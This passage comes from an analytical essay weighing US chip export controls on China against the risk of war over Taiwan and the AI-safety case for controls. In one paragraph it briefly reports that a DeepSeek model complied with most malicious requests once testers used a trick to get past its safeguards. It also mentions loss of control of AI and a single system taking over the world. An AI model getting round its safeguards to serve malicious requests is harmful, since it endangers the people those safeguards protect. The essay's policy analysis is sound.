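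Critics of the controls reply that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow and improve its chips. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter rules. The argument was stronger before 2026, because Beijing itself now protects Huawei by limiting imports and would probably continue even if Washington lifted every chip restriction.

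### Do controls work if they keep changing?

Controls can slow China down, and sales can encourage it to depend on Taiwan, only if they last. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington stopped and resumed H20 sales, briefly restricted chip-design software, permitted the H200, and then clamped down on rented computing. The day after the last of these rules came out, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200. Pham and Scholten argue that such inconsistency wastes the time that controls are supposed to gain. China knows it needs to replace American technology, and it keeps getting chances to stock up on that technology in the meantime.

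It also discourages buyers, because a company that has had to change its plans once will be more careful about relying on Nvidia again. Ma Jihua, another Chinese telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that companies planning to use the H200 for inference would now have to change their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the move to Chinese chips.

Pham and Scholten would limit controls to technology with direct military uses and state how China could get them lifted. They also want the controls to expire on a set date unless the government renews them, and they want the government to coordinate the rules closely with the companies affected. They approve of TSMC's Arizona fabs as a hedge, but think the United States should leave the rest of the supply chain spread among its allies, because trying to bring all of it home would weaken the ties that discourage war.

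This would be more predictable than the present policy, but hard to apply to AI accelerators. The same H200 can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks out military targets, so a rule limited to direct military uses would either cover nearly all accelerators or depend on what buyers promise to do with them. Pham and Scholten also don't say what China would have to do to get the controls lifted. If the condition were fewer military patrols around Taiwan, Beijing would probably refuse to bargain over what it calls an internal affair. Beijing might also expect Congress to extend any control due to expire.

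Congress may soon make the controls more consistent. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let it block licences to sell advanced chips to China. Other bills would require location tracking for such chips and give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented computing. The Business Times notes that together the bills would turn the controls into law that a president could not trade away in negotiations. They would probably keep more chips from China than today's rules do, but would also give Beijing less reason to hope for better access in future. Congress could in principle make permission to sell equally hard to reverse, but none of these bills does that.

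### Comparing the options

The table compares how four policies would probably affect the three mechanisms. The entries are inferences from the arguments so far, since nobody has measured these effects. They assume that Beijing lets Chinese companies buy whatever chips Washington allows.

| Controls on | Lost stake | Acquisition motive | Denial motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Small now, growing as Chinese fabs catch up with foreign machines | Weak | Moderate, growing as China needs TSMC less |
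| Tools only | Smallest | Weak | Weakest |
| Chips only | Largest | Strong at first, fading as Chinese fabs improve | Strongest |
| Chips and tools | Large, but growing slowly | Strong for longest, though China would struggle to run captured fabs | Strong, but an attack would help Chinese AI less |

Controlling only chipmaking tools, as Thompson suggests, looks best on all three counts. China would keep buying chips from Taiwan, have little need to capture the fabs, and lose much of its own supply if it destroyed them. Controlling only chips looks worst, because it would cut China off from TSMC while letting it buy the tools to build a replacement.

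But Beijing has been refusing most of the chips. If it continues, it will have about as little to lose from a war under a tools-only policy as it does now. The offer could still weaken its other motives for war. China is unlikely to invade Taiwan for chips it has declined to buy legally, and Beijing would find it harder to believe that Washington is determined to keep it behind in AI. Permitting sales might therefore make war slightly less likely even if it never restored China's dependence, provided that Beijing expected the permission to last.

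Whether permitting sales is worthwhile depends on what China would do with the chips it accepted. If, in the earlier formula, permitting sales raises the value of the Taiwanese chips China would lose from 5 to 8 and lowers its gain from cutting off a rival from 10 to 8, an attack becomes 5 points less attractive. If the extra computing power raised China's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, that would cancel the benefit. An increase that large seems unlikely in the next year or two, because most weapons don't need such chips, but it is quite possible over a decade.

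The case for controlling tools depends less on Beijing's decisions about imports, because slower Chinese fabs prolong China's need for Taiwan's chips whether companies buy them legally or from smugglers. The Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines for China, fits this half of Thompson's plan, but the other bills in Congress would restrict the chips as well. Beijing is lobbying against any further controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says Beijing needs to negotiate "night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the G20 summit in December and hold off on reimposing its rare earth controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

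## What does the war risk mean for supporting controls on AI-safety grounds?

Some of the strongest advocates of chip controls mainly fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, or that someone could use one to make a biological weapon. They want more time to prevent these outcomes. If the controls provide that time but also make a war over Taiwan more likely, these advocates have to weigh the risks from AI against the risk of war.

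### Buying time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the safety case for export controls on the *ChinaTalk* podcast in February 2025 (Schneider, 2025). If the United States and China are level in AI, he said, it makes sense for both to keep pushing ahead, because the technology is so valuable to their economies and armed forces. But if America were two years ahead, it could spend six months making its own systems safe and still be in front. A country can gain a lead by going faster or by holding its rival back. Going faster leaves less time for care, so Amodei wants export controls to provide part of the lead, though he admitted that the plan might be futile.

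The case also depends on how many governments have to agree. Congress can bind every American AI company with one law, but no law binds both the United States and China. Amodei told Schneider that a treaty might make AI 10% safer, which would be worth having. But he expected the two countries to race unless someone produced compelling evidence that AI threatened them both.

Amodei returned to the subject at Davos in January 2026, on stage with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis thought AI that could match people in every kind of thinking was probably five to ten years away. He said a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Amodei thought such AI might be only one or two years away and wished it would take as long as Hassabis expected. He said he couldn't simply slow down, because America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace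 and a deal with them would be very hard to enforce. If America stopped selling China chips, he argued, the race would instead be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

The chair asked Amodei about the Trump administration's view that chip sales tie China to American suppliers. He replied that this might make sense for telecoms equipment but not for something as powerful as AI. His answer was about how much AI matters, and didn't address whether such ties discourage war.

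Anthropic has made the same case to the Senate. Chhabra (2025) testified that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

### How big is the lead, and who would use it?

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that having ten times a rival's compute gives a lead of one to two years. It cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large chip sales to China. By the same estimate, having twice a rival's compute gives a lead of about four to seven months, so taking six months for extra care would use up most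 or all of it.

The controls had not produced a two-year lead in AI models by early 2026. Hassabis said in Davos that China was only months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts the gap at several months or more. It says the gap is this small because of loopholes in the controls and "distillation", in which Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thinks America might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington stopped both.

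So the safety case mostly supports tighter controls than the ones in force when Amodei spoke. Tighter controls would also cut China off from chips more completely, so they might carry a higher risk of war than the looser ones.

Export controls also do not make American companies use a lead over China to be more cautious. Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, who chaired the Davos discussion, noted that Google had caught up with OpenAI over the past year and that OpenAI had declared a "code red". Both companies are American, and they would keep racing each other however far China fell behind.

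Anthropic argues that close Chinese competition puts more pressure on companies to skip safety tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate. But America could already adopt modest rules without losing much of its lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model, which would cut a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times. A larger lead would matter for bigger steps, such as Amodei's six months.

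Supporters also assume that the developers left in front would be the more careful ones, and there is some evidence for this. By 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results, according to Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and so has a commercial interest in the controls. Separately, a US government centre found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

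### Doubts among people who fear AI

A week after the October 2022 rules came out, poppinfresh (2022) asked in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, how the rules would affect the risk of human extinction and similar disasters. Poppinfresh thought the controls might make conflict more likely, because the US and China would lose less from a war if their economies depended less on each other. But wars may be especially likely when one great power is about to overtake another, so controls that delayed China's rise could make conflict less likely. Poppinfresh couldn't tell which effect was larger, or whether the controls would reduce the total risk of extinction even if they made war more likely.

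Delaying the point at which China overtakes America reduces the danger only if the two countries are better prepared when it happens, or if it never happens.

One reader of the post, aogara, thought the rules would slow Chinese AI by a few years but reduce Washington's influence later, because once China no longer needed American chips, Washington couldn't use them to press for safety standards. Which effect matters more depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei told Schneider that the critical years would be 2026 to 2030 at the latest, and that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years. On that timetable, the delay would matter more than the lost influence.

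Others object that denying China chips makes it harder to negotiate a joint halt to dangerous AI work. A halt would require trust, and Beijing sees the controls as hostile. Beijing is also unlikely to accept second place permanently, so a deal would probably have to set the same limit for both countries. The further ahead America was, the more it would have to give up. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had largely caught up.

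Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks with China on AI safety to go best when America is far ahead. The Cold War offers some support for this view too. In 1963, when America still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, the two countries agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the treaty let both keep building weapons. A large American lead may therefore still allow modest agreements, such as common safety tests, but make an equal limit on AI capabilities harder to reach.

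Some people who favour chip sales argue that sales lower the risk of nuclear war because they weaken China's denial motive. They add that if several countries developed advanced AI at about the same time, no single system could easily take over the world. But each extra developer also adds to the risk of an accident or misuse.

Selling chips to China would leave most of the risk of nuclear war in place, because China claimed Taiwan long before anyone worried about AI. Chinese leaders also don't seem to expect superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten describes their strategy as "fast follow", which means they accept being a year or two behind in AI models and hope to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government that thought superintelligence was close would be unlikely to accept that delay.

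The safety case for controls is strongest if its supporters are right about AI and Beijing doesn't yet believe them, but Beijing could change its mind.

### A break-even example

Some invented figures show how much the controls would have to achieve. Suppose they raise the chance of a war over Taiwan by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that such a war raises the chance of a permanent catastrophe, such as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, by 5 points. The added risk is

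0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1 points. The controls then reduce the total risk of permanent catastrophe only if they cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 points. If that risk was 10% to begin with, they would have to bring it below 9.9%.

That sounds easy, but the result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows.

| Rise in the chance of war | Rise in the chance of permanent catastrophe if there is a war | Cut in AI risk needed to break even |
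|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.025 points |
| 2 points | 5 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 points | 20 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 points | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 points | 20 points | 2 points |

In the last row, the controls would have to cut a 10% risk by a fifth, which would be a large effect for an export rule. But that row's assumption of a 10-point rise in the chance of war is probably too pessimistic, because Beijing's aims in Taiwan are mainly political and it has mostly responded to the controls with trade measures.

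The table leaves out the people the war itself would kill. Suppose a conventional war would kill a million people, with a 5% chance of turning nuclear and killing another 200 million. The expected death toll would be 11 million, so a 2-point rise in the chance of war would add 220,000 expected deaths. If the war also cost the world economy $10 trillion, the same rise would add $200 billion in expected losses, nearly four times the subsidies in the Chips Act.

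How much these losses change the answer depends on how many people would die in the AI disaster that the controls might prevent. To offset the 220,000 expected deaths from the extra war risk, the controls would have to cut the probability of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by about another 0.003 percentage points, or the probability of one that kills 10 million by 2.2 points. The war risk should therefore matter much more to people who expect AI disasters to be terrible but survivable than to people who expect extinction.

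The controls might also make AI more dangerous. Geoffrey Miller, another reader who replied to poppinfresh, thought the 2022 rules would tell Beijing that Washington saw itself in an AI arms race, and that China would respond by putting more money and talent into AI. Suppose there is a 25% chance that America uses its extra lead carefully, which cuts AI risk by 2 points, and a 40% chance that the controls make both countries race harder, which adds 1 point. In points, the average effect is a cut of

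0.25 × 2 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.1

This barely offsets the war risk in the first example. If the chance of harder racing is 60% instead, the result is −0.1, so the controls increase the risk from AI even without counting the war risk.

A supporter of controls could reply that China was already spending heavily on chips and AI, and that a shortage of compute limits what extra effort can achieve. That makes a more intense race less likely, but American companies could still use the contest with China as a reason to hurry. Unless the war risk is near the top of the table's range, the result depends more on whether the controls lead to more care or more haste than on whether they raise the chance of war by 1 percentage point or by 3.

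### What would a war do to AI development?

The figure of 5 points combines several effects of a war, and some of them might make AI less dangerous.

A war that stopped Taiwan's fabs would slow AI down. In the earlier example, the leading country had 14 units of compute two years after an attack. Without the attack, it would have had that much in less than five months, so the attack set it back by about 20 months. Better software could make up for part of this delay. But Anthropic points out that developers need compute to find and test software improvements, so software progress would slow down too. Safety researchers would have more time to study existing systems.

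But the lead that supporters had hoped to use for safety work would shrink. In the same example, if the rival's compute keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would need more than five years to reach the leader's total at the end of the second year if there is no attack, but only about two if there is one. When new fabs eventually opened, developers would quickly get a great deal of compute, along with the software improvements they had found while chips were scarce, so AI might then advance very suddenly.

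In a war, governments would probably use much of the remaining compute for military purposes. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. The company thinks a government could deploy a new targeting or hacking capability within weeks. Wartime officials would have little patience for long safety tests, and secrecy would keep outsiders from checking the results.

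Military programmes can also outlast the fear that started them. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but nearly everyone else carried on.

A war over Taiwan would probably stop US-China talks on AI, at least for a while. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taipei in 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military ones, even though the crisis was only diplomatic. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

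A frightening enough crisis can also lead rivals to cooperate. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a direct communications line and signed the 1963 test ban. If Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, inspectors would have fewer new chips to track. The United States would also have a smaller lead, so it would give up less by accepting equal limits. But the Cuban crisis ended without a war, so it is a better guide to what might follow a blockade that Beijing called off than to what might follow an invasion.

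### What could a supporter do?

People who support the controls for safety reasons can also try to lower the risk of war in other ways. The most direct is to make an attack on Taiwan less likely to succeed, for example by supplying it with sea mines, drones and anti-ship missiles. In the formula used earlier, a lower chance of success could cancel the effect of China's smaller stake in Taiwan's chips. Larger stocks of gas and coal would also help, by making a blockade less effective without threatening China. A rapid arms build-up could tempt Beijing to attack before it was complete, so supporters might also want Washington and Taipei to reassure Beijing that they won't change Taiwan's legal status.

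Making more chips outside Taiwan would weaken China's motive to deny them to America and would protect the American lead that the safety case for controls relies on. Packaging plants are probably the most urgent to build. But more plants would also mean more accelerators and faster AI progress in peacetime, which some people who support controls on safety grounds would not welcome.

Supporters of the controls can also press for laws that make AI developers use any lead to proceed more cautiously. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for safety research and transparency rules alongside the chip controls, according to Semafor. Without such measures, the controls would carry the same risk of war but bring much less safety benefit.

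Limits that applied to both countries would do the most to answer the objection about trust. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor whether countries properly regulated their largest AI training runs. Under a companion agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the best chips. China could then get the chips by accepting the rules, instead of facing a ban with no stated conditions for lifting it.

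To enforce this, governments would give every advanced chip an identity number, record it in a registry and carry out random audits. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in data centres. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of nuclear-related equipment under international controls has between 6 and 59. That should make chips easier to track, as long as developers still need huge numbers of them in one place.

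Beijing might refuse to let inspectors in, and it would certainly want them to visit American data centres too. The offer of chips also loses value as Huawei and SMIC expand, because China could train models on unregistered chips.

Time may be the biggest problem. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, but Amodei thinks the critical period will come by 2030. Washington could start on some of the groundwork, such as a chip registry and technology that reports where chips are, without waiting for China. Astral Codex Ten notes that tracking chips would help to catch smugglers now and to monitor an international pause later.
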